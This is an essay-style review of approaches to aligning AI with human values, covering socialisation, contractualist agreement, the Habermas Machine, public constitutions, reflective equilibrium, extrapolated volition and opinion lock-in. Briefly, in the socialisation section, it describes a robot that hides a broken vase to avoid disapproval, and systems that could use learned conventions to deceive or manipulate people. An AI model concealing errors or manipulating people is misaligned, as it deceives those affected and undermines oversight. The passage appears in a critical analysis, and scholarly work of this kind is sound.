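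Children also copy unnecessary actions, such as tapping a box before opening it because an adult did, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, children often do this because they think the action is a norm. A 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied such actions selectively when copying meant a material loss. The models apparently were not selective in this way. But no child took part in the debates, and a child who watches someone open a box can often see which actions make it open. A lightning bolt looks no more like a rule than a star does, so a newcomer has to notice who uses each one and what happens when somebody leaves it out.

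The experiment is a narrow test of normative competence. Its norms mostly concern wording and format, its only sanction is a refusal to help, and the members enforce the norm almost mechanically. Real groups tolerate some breaches, punish others severely and disagree about which to tolerate and which to punish. The newcomer was also small, and most of the modules ran on models far weaker than the best available in October 2026. More capable models might do much better, since Gemma 4 31B did about twice as well as the smaller ones. Even so, successful copying is poor evidence that a model knows which behaviour the group requires.

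### Socialising a machine

Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, proposes that machines acquire values roughly as children do. He thinks human moral decisions come mainly from intuition and emotion, and that people absorb values by living among others who approve or disapprove of what they do. Designers could make a machine receptive to the same signals, which would guide it in situations they had not foreseen. He expects this to be most useful for systems with a physical or virtual body.

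Janhonen acknowledges that such machines "would prioritise conformity by minimising detected or expected disapproval". Suppose a robot manages a queue of ten people, and a diabetic at the back urgently needs sugar. Nine people will frown if the robot lets her go first, and only she will frown if it makes her wait. A robot that minimised the number of frowns would therefore make her wait. Its designers could give more weight to serious complaints, but somebody would then have to decide which complaints were serious, which the robot was supposed to learn from people's reactions.

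Minimising *detected* disapproval also rewards concealment. A robot that broke a vase could avoid disapproval by hiding the pieces. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that systems skilled at adopting a group's conventions could use them to deceive or manipulate its members.

### Enforcement and power

H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a gunman can force a bank clerk to hand over money without putting the clerk under any obligation to do so. Theories of enforced norms can exclude the gunman, because other people do not join in enforcing his demands, but they cannot so easily exclude a caste system in which almost everyone, including many at the bottom, punishes people who step out of their place. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms need not be fair or efficient, and that they may shift with the balance of power.

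Separating important rules from silly ones doesn't solve this problem. Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, a rule against slaves running away is important, because obeying it directly benefits the slaves' owners. A machine that had to choose between that rule and a dress code would give up the dress code.

How people enforce a rule is better evidence of whether they regard it as legitimate than the fact that they enforce it. If only those who benefit from the rule punish breaches, power is a likely explanation. It is more likely that people regard the rule as legitimate if bystanders with nothing to gain also object to breaches, enforcers accept the same treatment when they break it, and people comply when nobody could catch them. These signs can still mislead, because people sometimes enforce a norm that most of them privately dislike, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil.

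A learner that relies on enforcement can also miss moral claims that nobody enforces. An employer may humiliate a servant every day without anyone objecting, because the servant would lose her job for objecting and the guests want to be invited back. A machine that learned only from sanctions would classify the humiliation as acceptable and answering back as wrong.

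## Deriving norms from agreement, real or simulated

Contractualists think moral norms are valid because people could agree to them under fair conditions. No record of punishments contains the humiliated servant's complaint, but one way to bring it out is to ask whether she could accept a rule that lets employers treat servants this way. If contractualists are right, developers may not need a list of principles. They could instead formalise the procedure by which people would reach agreement, and leave its results open.

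### Two tests, tried on a queue

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To apply this test, we compare the objections that individuals could make to a principle with their objections to the alternatives. If a shop serves everyone strictly in order, a diabetic at the back of the queue who urgently needs sugar may collapse. If urgent medical need goes first, the man at the head of the queue waits another minute. The diabetic's objection is much stronger, so she can reasonably reject strict order, but he can't reasonably reject the exception.

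Scanlon's test applies to principles that everyone may use, and it compares objections one person at a time without adding them up. A man with ten people ahead of him in a queue could save ten minutes by pushing in, while each of the others would lose only one. Although this comparison may seem to favour him, even he has a reason to reject a principle that lets anyone facing a long wait push in, because the queue would soon break down.

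Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion in which anyone may take part, question any claim and express any need without being pressured. Under his universalisation principle, the participants should check whether they could all freely accept the consequences and side effects that the norm would probably have for each person's interests if everyone followed it.

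If the shop lets customers with urgent needs go first, some people will exaggerate, and a shy diabetic may never ask. Somebody working out the rule alone could easily forget the shy customer, who might mention the problem herself if invited to speak. Habermas therefore wanted norms to be argued out with the people affected, who can contest them, rather than reasoned out alone. A careful person can at least try to apply Scanlon's test in her head, so a machine that simulates agreement is easier to defend on Scanlon's view than on Habermas's.

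### Cheaper substitutes for a negotiation

People can't meet to negotiate every minor question, such as what to do when a customer drops a spoon. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate an ideal agreement with methods that use fewer resources. People can negotiate, or a machine can simulate the negotiation or reuse an earlier result. The agreement can cover a single case, the weight given to each person's welfare, or a general rule.

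| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The machine simulates | The machine reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The customers discuss whether this woman may go first | It predicts what they would agree to ("virtual bargaining") | It follows the most similar precedent |
| The weight of each person's welfare | A health body negotiates how to share scarce resources | It infers how much weight a choice would seem to give each person | It applies weights settled earlier, perhaps equal ones |
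| A rule | A legislature debates a law | It imagines everyone acting on the rule ("universalisation") | It applies an existing rule |

Levine and colleagues would keep real negotiation mainly for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite settlement. A stored rule is best for ordinary cases, as long as the circumstances it was meant for still hold. Stored weights are useful when negotiating would take too much effort and adding up the weighted benefits would give a similar answer. Simulated bargaining suits cases unusual or important enough to justify the extra computation.

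They also express the choice mathematically. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be what person $i$ gains from arrangement $x$, compared with no cooperation. An ideal agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains, a solution to bargaining problems that comes from the mathematician John Nash. The machine chooses the method $m$, leading to arrangement $x_m$ at a cost of $C$, that maximises the expected value of

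$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)$$

Suppose we score each method by multiplying two people's gains and subtracting the effort the method takes. Simulated bargaining finds an arrangement from which each person gains 4, and takes 3 units of effort, so it scores 13. A rule leads to gains of 3 and 4 and takes 0.5 units of effort, so it scores only 11.5. In an easier case, where the rule leads to the same arrangement as the simulation, the rule scores higher, with 15.5 against 13.

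The subtraction makes the result depend on the units. If the deduction for simulation were 5, the rule would score higher in the first case, by 11.5 to 11. But if the designers measured people's gains in units half the size, the products would be 64 for simulation and 48 for the rule, and simulation would score well ahead. Somebody therefore has to decide how much computation a given benefit to people is worth.

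Nash's solution also reflects bargaining power. Suppose two people will receive \$100 if they can agree how to divide it. Without an agreement, one gets \$60 from elsewhere and the other gets nothing. If the first takes $x$ dollars, the product of their gains is $(x-60)(100-x)$, which is highest when $x$ is 80, so the person who needs the agreement more gets \$20. On Scanlon's test, she could ask why her poor alternative should count against her, and it is hard to think of a good answer. Levine and colleagues say that much of their framework would work with other standards, including Scanlon's.

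They tested part of it on 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a protected file when nobody can reach the colleague who owns it. In the hard half, breaking the rule benefits everyone involved. Models told to apply rules wrote short answers but often got the hard cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were right nearly every time but wrote much longer answers. When the prompt told models to choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, they kept most of the accuracy and wrote less.

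However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the same contractualist standard that the negotiation prompt asked the models to apply. A near-perfect score shows that models can follow this reasoning when told to, but it doesn't show that the people affected would have agreed. In the hard cases, everyone also gained from the same choice, which made agreement relatively easy.

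### When only machines deliberate

Simulation is harder when people's values conflict. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, meetings where a cross-section of the public deliberates about policy. The agents ran on leading models from late 2025. Before and after each discussion, they rated statements about the topic and ranked several policies, as the human participants had done.

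Flechtner's main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, does not reward agreement as such. It measures whether people whose reasons are similar also want similar policies, and whether people who want different policies have correspondingly different reasons. For each pair of participants, let $c$ be the correlation between their ratings of the statements and $p$ the correlation between their policy rankings. Then

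$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{the average of } |c-p| \text{ over all pairs}$$

The score falls when two people want the same policy for opposite reasons, but not when they disagree about the policy as much as they disagree about the reasons.

The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones (2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale). But even when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, the index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle and fell on some contested topics, such as begging policy in Uppsala. The agents' answers also began only about a third as far apart as people's, and discussion moved them slightly further apart, whereas it brought people closer together.

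Part of the difference may come from this similar start. A group of identical agents would have a perfect index of 1 before any of them spoke, so a group that starts close together may have less room to improve. To test whether more variety would help, Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on real participants. These agents started further apart than people do, but in 60 discussions the index did not detectably improve. Their agreement about reasons rose by nearly as much as people's, and their agreement about policies did not change. This was a small pilot with two models and three topics, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results do not support letting a simulated assembly replace a real one on a divisive question.

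A perfect simulation would not satisfy Habermas either, because the people affected would have had no chance to contest it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes Levine and colleagues' proposal to anticipate people's objections as a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, and discussion with those people as the "hard" version. A developer could use both by first simulating objections and then asking people what the simulation missed.

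### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built a system that helps real people look for agreement and named it after Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how the Habermas Machine works with groups of about five:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
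2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to select the statements it shows.
4. The participants rank these statements and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system repeats the drafting and selection with the criticisms included. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

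The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had been given some training and promised a bonus, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

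People's positions changed too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, which suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to bring people together. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

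A machine that seeks endorsement could simply write what the majority wants. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis program to estimate how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators', but no more likely to include the minority view.

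Several critics object to training the machine to maximise endorsement. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions what kind of agreement it generates. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation structured to end in consensus. For Habermas, people who argue sincerely have to assume that agreement is possible, but they shouldn't search for whatever wording everyone will sign. A machine trained to maximise endorsement does search for such wording. Everyone in a shop might endorse "queues should be fair, with sensible exceptions for people in genuine need", including two customers who disagree completely about whether a diabetic customer should go first.

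Flechtner also argues that participants' rankings cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording they could all tolerate. The changes in people's positions are some evidence that more than wording was involved, because the researchers measured positions separately from endorsement. But people can shift towards a group without understanding anyone's reasons, and the participants never spoke to one another. Palomo Hernández (2025) complains in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system gives humans a secondary role.

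Zaghouani suggests letting participants trace each phrase of a statement to the contributions behind it, challenge phrases that misrepresent them and vote on the final text. He also wants every statement to include a line listing the remaining conflicts. That line would help with the queue formula, because the two customers would at least see that they had not settled anything. So far the system is an untested design.

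### Asking which value is wiser

If people who disagree about a policy care about similar things, it may be better to reconcile their values than their opinions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman collect values, each on its own card, and organise them in a "moral graph". A language model groups cards whose values could be wiser or less wise versions of each other, then writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, which applies only in the story's context.

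They define one value as wiser than another if it clarifies what was really important in the other or balances it with other important values. For example, a cashier in a story might at first care that everyone is served in order, and later come to care that nobody has to wait longer than they can bear. Participants could agree that this was an improvement even if they began with different views about exceptions. Of the participants, 70.3% said they had learned about other participants' values from the process, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for them.

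The stories are a weak point because the model writes them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant may be responding more to a persuasive story than to the values. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help separate the two effects.

Majority votes also don't guarantee a consistent order. Suppose three people rank three values from wisest to least wise. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three think A is wiser than B, two think B is wiser than C, and two think C is wiser than A. The arrows in the graph then form a circle and no value is the wisest, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Researchers could see the circle in the graph, but they couldn't tell from it what a machine should do.

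All three of these researchers, along with Levine and Tessler, also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), so the proposals are not independent of one another. The paper argues that neither numerical preferences nor plain text is a good format for values. A recorded preference shows that a man keeps scrolling through his phone at night, but not whether he enjoys the company or cannot stop. A text such as a constitution can state that connection matters, but it has no fixed structure that separates a value from a slogan.

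Edelman and colleagues therefore call for "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without choosing which values people should hold. Such a model would have to distinguish values from impulses and addictions, represent commitments that people hold together, and record the reasons behind a value so that a machine can apply it in new situations. A machine might then recognise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

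They list "Still mostly theoretical" among the problems of their own approach. The requirement to separate values from other influences raises a harder problem. A father may regard family honour as one of his deepest values, while his daughter experiences it as pressure. A model favours the father if it counts family honour as a value, and the daughter if it does not. Any grammar of values strict enough to be useful will probably have to favour one side in some such disputes.

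### Constitutions drafted by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a website that identifies statements supported across groups that otherwise disagree. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. The principles shared roughly half their ideas with the company's own constitution. On tests of language and mathematics, the model did about as well as one trained on that constitution, and it showed less social bias.

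This approach has influenced later work more than it has replaced companies' existing practices. Anthropic's own staff wrote its January 2026 constitution. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible responses, compared their judgements with its Model Spec and adopted some of the changes that the differences suggested. In both projects, the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

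Schuster and Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) considers whether crowdsourced judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional training can justify a model's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree. It concludes that none of them gives enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it anyway.

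Steingrüber and Baum reply that these techniques are for putting norms into a machine, not for choosing them. Either a public vote or a committee of philosophers could supply the principles for a constitution. This is a fair correction. It means that the techniques don't cause the lack of legitimacy, but also that improving them won't fix it.

A large vote might help with both problems, but only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently on a question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Someone who thinks that agreement makes a norm valid can't use the theorem without explaining what the voters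 are right about.

Steingrüber and Baum think legitimacy matters most where an AI system restricts what people can do. If an assistant refuses to order meat, its designers have imposed a standard on a user who rejects it. This may be coercion if everyone has to shop through the same assistant, but not if she can easily use another one or buy the meat herself. Keeping differently aligned systems available could therefore reduce the need for agreement, though it would do little for other people affected by what a user's chosen assistant does.

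They also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a machine. Anthropic's vote had this difficulty. The public constitution left out statements that divided the two main groups of voters, such as one about prioritising marginalised communities. A model still has to respond when these subjects come up, and its response will then depend on something that the two groups did not both accept.

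### Defending a verdict under questioning

If a machine's verdicts must be justifiable to people, one can also test whether it can defend them. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A model serving as examiner classified each argument by type, such as from consequences or from a rule, and asked the critical questions that go with that type. For an argument from consequences, such a question might be how likely the consequences are. Two models then judged whether the answers were reasonable to believe, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

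Only 18.2% of the models' defences failed, meaning that they got the lowest mark on at least one measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 54.8% of the time, and Llama 3.3, which failed 50.6%, accounted for about two-thirds of these failures. GPT-5.4 failed only 1% of the time, though both it and Claude were among the judges. The models rarely contradicted themselves. In weak defences, they usually hedged, often using words such as "might" and "could".

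Hedging is a fault when trying to win a debate, but not necessarily when trying to reach agreement. If a robot sends a customer to the back of the queue and she tells it that she is diabetic, it should give way. Henselmans and colleagues accept this and point out that their dilemmas had no affected person who could accept or reject a concession. Their test therefore measures how well a model argues, which is quite different from what Habermas wanted. A defender of slavery with true facts and consistent premises could presumably do well on it.

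Depending on the model, about 20% to 42% of the justifications written for the reader used a different type of argument from the reasoning that came before the verdict. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. A person might therefore refute such a justification without addressing the considerations that had led to the verdict.

### Who takes part, what is reasonable and when to stop

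Every version of the procedure needs a list of participants. A discussion among the customers in a shop leaves out the staff and the woman who no longer comes because she can't stand for long. Babies, animals and people not yet born cannot take part. Others can speak for them, but someone has to choose those representatives. Voting on the list doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide who votes. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar difficulty with the rules. Any recognisably democratic procedure makes moral assumptions, for instance that votes should be equal, and some of the people affected may reject them.

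Scanlon's test also depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Suppose the man at the head of the queue rejects the exception for urgent need. If his objection fails because it would be unfair to the diabetic, the test has used the idea of fairness that it was meant to explain. Scanlon can reply that we only have to compare how much each person has at stake. That works well when the stakes are a collapse and a minute's wait, but less well when people disagree about what counts as a burden, as when one person objects to hearing blasphemy and another to keeping quiet. A machine could learn from examples which objections people consider reasonable, but if the examples came from a caste system, it would learn to treat a servant's objections as unreasonable.

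The choice of when to stop the procedure can also affect the result. Ideal discourse continues until nobody has anything new to say, but the Habermas Machine allows about 15 minutes and one round of criticism per question. That round gave minority opinions more weight, and a second might have changed their weight again. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that there is no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Revel and Pénigaud would treat the outputs of such systems as compasses that help people find a direction, not as binding decisions.

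A robot at a shop counter has less freedom, because it must serve somebody next. It can treat the customers' last agreement as good enough for now, serve the diabetic, and let the man who had to wait explain why he thinks that was a mistake.

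## Moral change and who has the standing to make it

An agreement that is good enough for now can improve only if somebody objects to it while most people still accept it. But if "wrong" means "contrary to the norms we share", the first person to call an accepted practice wrong is mistaken by definition, and a machine that has learned those norms faithfully will give the majority's answer. Realists raise this case against intersubjectivism, but developers face the problem even if realism is true, because their training data come largely from people who accept the practices of their time.

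### A majority that changed its mind

In 1958 the polling company Gallup began asking Americans whether they approved of marriage between Black and White people. In 2021, 94% did (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021).

| Year | Share who approved | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | disapprove |
| 1968 | 20% | disapprove |
| 1997 | 64% | approve |
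| 2021 | 94% | approve |

More Americans disapproved of interracial marriage than approved of it until 1983, according to Gallup, so a model trained on each year's most common answer would have labelled these marriages wrong until then. A model that required an outright majority would have labelled them acceptable only in 1997. The Supreme Court had legalised them nationwide thirty years earlier.

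The verdict also depends on whose majority the model learns. In 1968, 17% of White adults approved, compared with 56% of non-White adults. A model trained only on non-White adults' answers would have returned a verdict of approval 29 years before the country as a whole approved. Giving the two groups equal weight would have produced only 36.5% approval. A developer in 1968 would have needed a reason to give the smaller group's view more weight without assuming that view was right. One possible reason is that the stigma fell most heavily on that group, which the developer could have known without first settling the moral question.

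She might instead have looked at the trend. Approval rose by 16 points between 1958 and 1968, and a straight line through those two figures reaches 50% in late 1986. That is a fairly good forecast, about a decade early at most. But nobody could have drawn the line in 1958, when there was only one figure, and it reaches an absurd 100% in 2018. More importantly, somebody who defended these marriages in 1958 was claiming that people had no good reason to disapprove, not forecasting a poll. Her claim would have been just as strong if approval had stayed at 4% for ever.

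It is therefore a mistake to define "wrong" by what most people accept. On that definition, these marriages stopped being wrong sometime in the 1980s or 1990s, although the marriages themselves had not changed. Julian's version of intersubjectivism avoids this result in many cases, because it allows a whole society to be wrong by standards its members already hold. People then need a way to find such mistakes.

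### Revising judgements and principles together

John Rawls described a method for revising moral views, called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that fit and explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may change either, and she continues until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

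Suppose a man in 1958 disapproves of interracial marriage but also believes that adults should be free to marry whom they choose. In the narrow version of the method, he would look for principles that fit his existing judgements, making only small corrections to those judgements. He might settle on "adults may marry whom they choose within their own race". In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, he must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and scientific findings. If he disapproves because of false beliefs about biology, he loses his reason for the racial restriction. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically in this way.

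A machine could help with much of this work by finding judgements that conflict, suggesting principles and pointing out false beliefs, as reformers often do. But the method does not determine how to resolve a conflict. The man could decide that he had been wrong about interracial marriage, or that he had been too generous about the freedom to marry, and either change would make his views consistent.

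Critics such as Richard Brandt therefore object that the method can turn prejudices into a tidy system. People who start from different judgements may also end with different principles. T. M. Scanlon replies that someone can follow the method conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the result, because others can ask whether each revision was a good one. That is a reasonable reply for a philosopher, but a developer who wanted the method to produce verdicts automatically would have to build in a way to judge the revisions.

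Even the choice of which judgements to start from can work against moral reform. Rawls proposed setting aside judgements that people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Discarding his hesitant judgements would remove the ones most likely to change his mind. A developer who kept only the examples on which annotators were confident would risk excluding the same kind of judgement from a model's training data.

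### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving moral revision to a very powerful AI, which should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should also allow for how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".

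In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred will see that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become free of hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

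Yudkowsky designed the proposal partly with reformers in mind. He recalls that Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and asks which present practices will look as bad to later generations. The AI is supposed to work out in advance what will horrify them. It should consider how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. If the prediction becomes too uncertain, the AI should wait or shut down safely.

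But extrapolation needs a standard of improvement. Learning which box holds the diamond is plainly an improvement, and so is losing a false belief about biology. It is much less clear that becoming "more the people we wished we were" is one. A segregationist in 1958 might have wished he were firmer in his convictions and less easily moved by sympathy. If the AI extrapolated him according to his own ideals, he might become a more determined segregationist. If the programmers ruled out that development, they would be deciding what counts as moral growth, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

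Yudkowsky proposes that the procedure itself should be open to revision, so that people's extrapolated wishes determine the method of extrapolation. He admits that the programmers must still supply the first definition, and that different starting definitions might lead to different results.

*Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition for status can push a value to extremes while the people involved experience the change as moral progress. In China, for example, filial piety became more demanding over time, until people held up as a moral example someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. People who had "grown up farther together" in that competition might have endorsed each step.

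One reply in the same discussion argues that moral reflection may have no single correct endpoint, but that there are certainly bad ways to do it. People might well agree that reflection goes badly when somebody lies to them or frightens them, even if they disagree about where good reflection would lead. This more modest standard would exclude some extrapolations, though probably not that of the calm and sincere segregationist.

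### Learning the direction of change from history

A less ambitious idea is to learn how moral views have changed and use the pattern to anticipate later changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of models and tests for this purpose. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3, an openly available language model, to stand in for the people of that time.

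They then measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, which they reduced to a list of 19 numbers covering such things as attitudes to killing, loyalty and views of the world. Two models have similar values if their lists point in similar directions. There are three tests, in which each step represents a century:

- **Follow.** An AI system learns from each century's preferences in turn, and scores well if it stays close to that century's values.
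- **Predict.** The system sees the same preferences but scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The system also influences the model that stands in for people, which trains on the system's output. The score depends on how close that model comes to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared "lifelong" methods, which retrain on the latest preferences, with "extrapolative" methods, which extend the trend in those preferences, as the straight line did with the Gallup figures, and train on the forecast. The table gives the scores for systems trained with direct preference optimisation. Where a method had two versions, the table uses the one that started each century from the previous century's system.

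| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Methods designed to predict future changes therefore did slightly worse at prediction than a method that only followed changes as they happened. Second-order extrapolation did best on the Coevolve test. With reinforcement learning from human feedback in place of direct preference optimisation, it also did best at both following and predicting, but some combinations did very badly or left the model unable to complete the test. The researchers call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

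The historical models are also a weak substitute for historical people. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century text, so it could still reflect modern attitudes. Qiu and colleagues report that the models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the text is also in English.

The remaining problem is that the scores treat closeness to later values as progress, and better models would not solve it. The researchers chose this measure to avoid assuming any particular direction of progress. But a system that learned from Chinese texts about filial piety would earn a higher score for predicting the spread of the broth custom. It would need to know why people changed their minds, and whether their reasons were good, to distinguish the end of a prejudice from the growth of a harmful custom.

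### When machines hand people's opinions back to them

ProgressGym's Coevolve test reflects a worry that a machine trained on current opinion may help preserve it. People learn what others think partly from the machine, and the machine then learns from what those people say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief that is very hard to dislodge.

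In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements of her own and also hears the AI's estimate. The AI forms its estimate partly from what the people currently believe. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Everybody treats the AI as an independent source, so each person counts her own earlier opinion again when it comes back to her. Their beliefs fail to settle on the truth if

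$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Suppose there are 100 people, with $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2, so the confidence inherited from earlier rounds doubles with each pass round the loop. New measurements add confidence much more slowly, so errors from the first few rounds come to dominate. If $\lambda_1$ is only 0.05, the product is 0.5, old errors fade, and people eventually find the right answer. In a group this size, early errors can dominate even when both weights are just above 0.1, though people may well give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

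The model assumes that there is a true answer that people can measure, but it is debatable what would count as a measurement in ethics. Perhaps the nearest thing is what someone learns from her own life, such as what it is like to be married to a person her neighbours will not speak to. The danger is that her experience will count for very little against an opinion that everyone keeps hearing.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a disputed topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert but only summarised the group's opinions. On each of the four topics, opinions converged on one extreme. The researchers had told the agents how far to trust the expert, and language models may be easier to sway than people. The simulation therefore illustrates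 the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Their evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, followed individually, all six measures suggested a decline after such changes, but the decline was statistically significant on only two.

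This is some evidence that new versions affect what people write about, but only weak evidence of lock-in. People may mention fewer moral topics to a chatbot without changing their minds about any of them, and Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred. They describe the evidence as early-stage and call for experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

Experiments show that advice from a language model can change a moral judgement on a single occasion. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave Americans an argument written by ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's verdicts moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have judged the same way without it, and people who don't notice an influence are unlikely to discount it. The experiment doesn't show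 how long such changes last or whether they spread, which matters more for lock-in.

### Advice, demands and responsibility

Besides influencing opinion, a human reformer demands that people change and can be held to account for what she asks. Robert Sparrow doubts that a machine could make such a demand or be held to account for it. His paper *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment the father would probably survive, in poorer health, but without it he would probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on the work of professional ethicists what to do, follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly.

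Sparrow compares Adam with one man who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments and another who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Neither does anything foolish, but Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral thought. The argument that follows has roughly these steps:

1. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. Adam cannot hand it over, and any remorse will be for what he did.
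2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character. The same words can be wise from one person and glib from another.
3. A machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice that would let people tell whether it was serious. It therefore has no moral authority.
4. Nobody can make sense of a machine's feeling remorse, so no decision is a moral decision *for the machine*.
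5. The designers and users of machines therefore do all the ethics, and they are responsible for the results.

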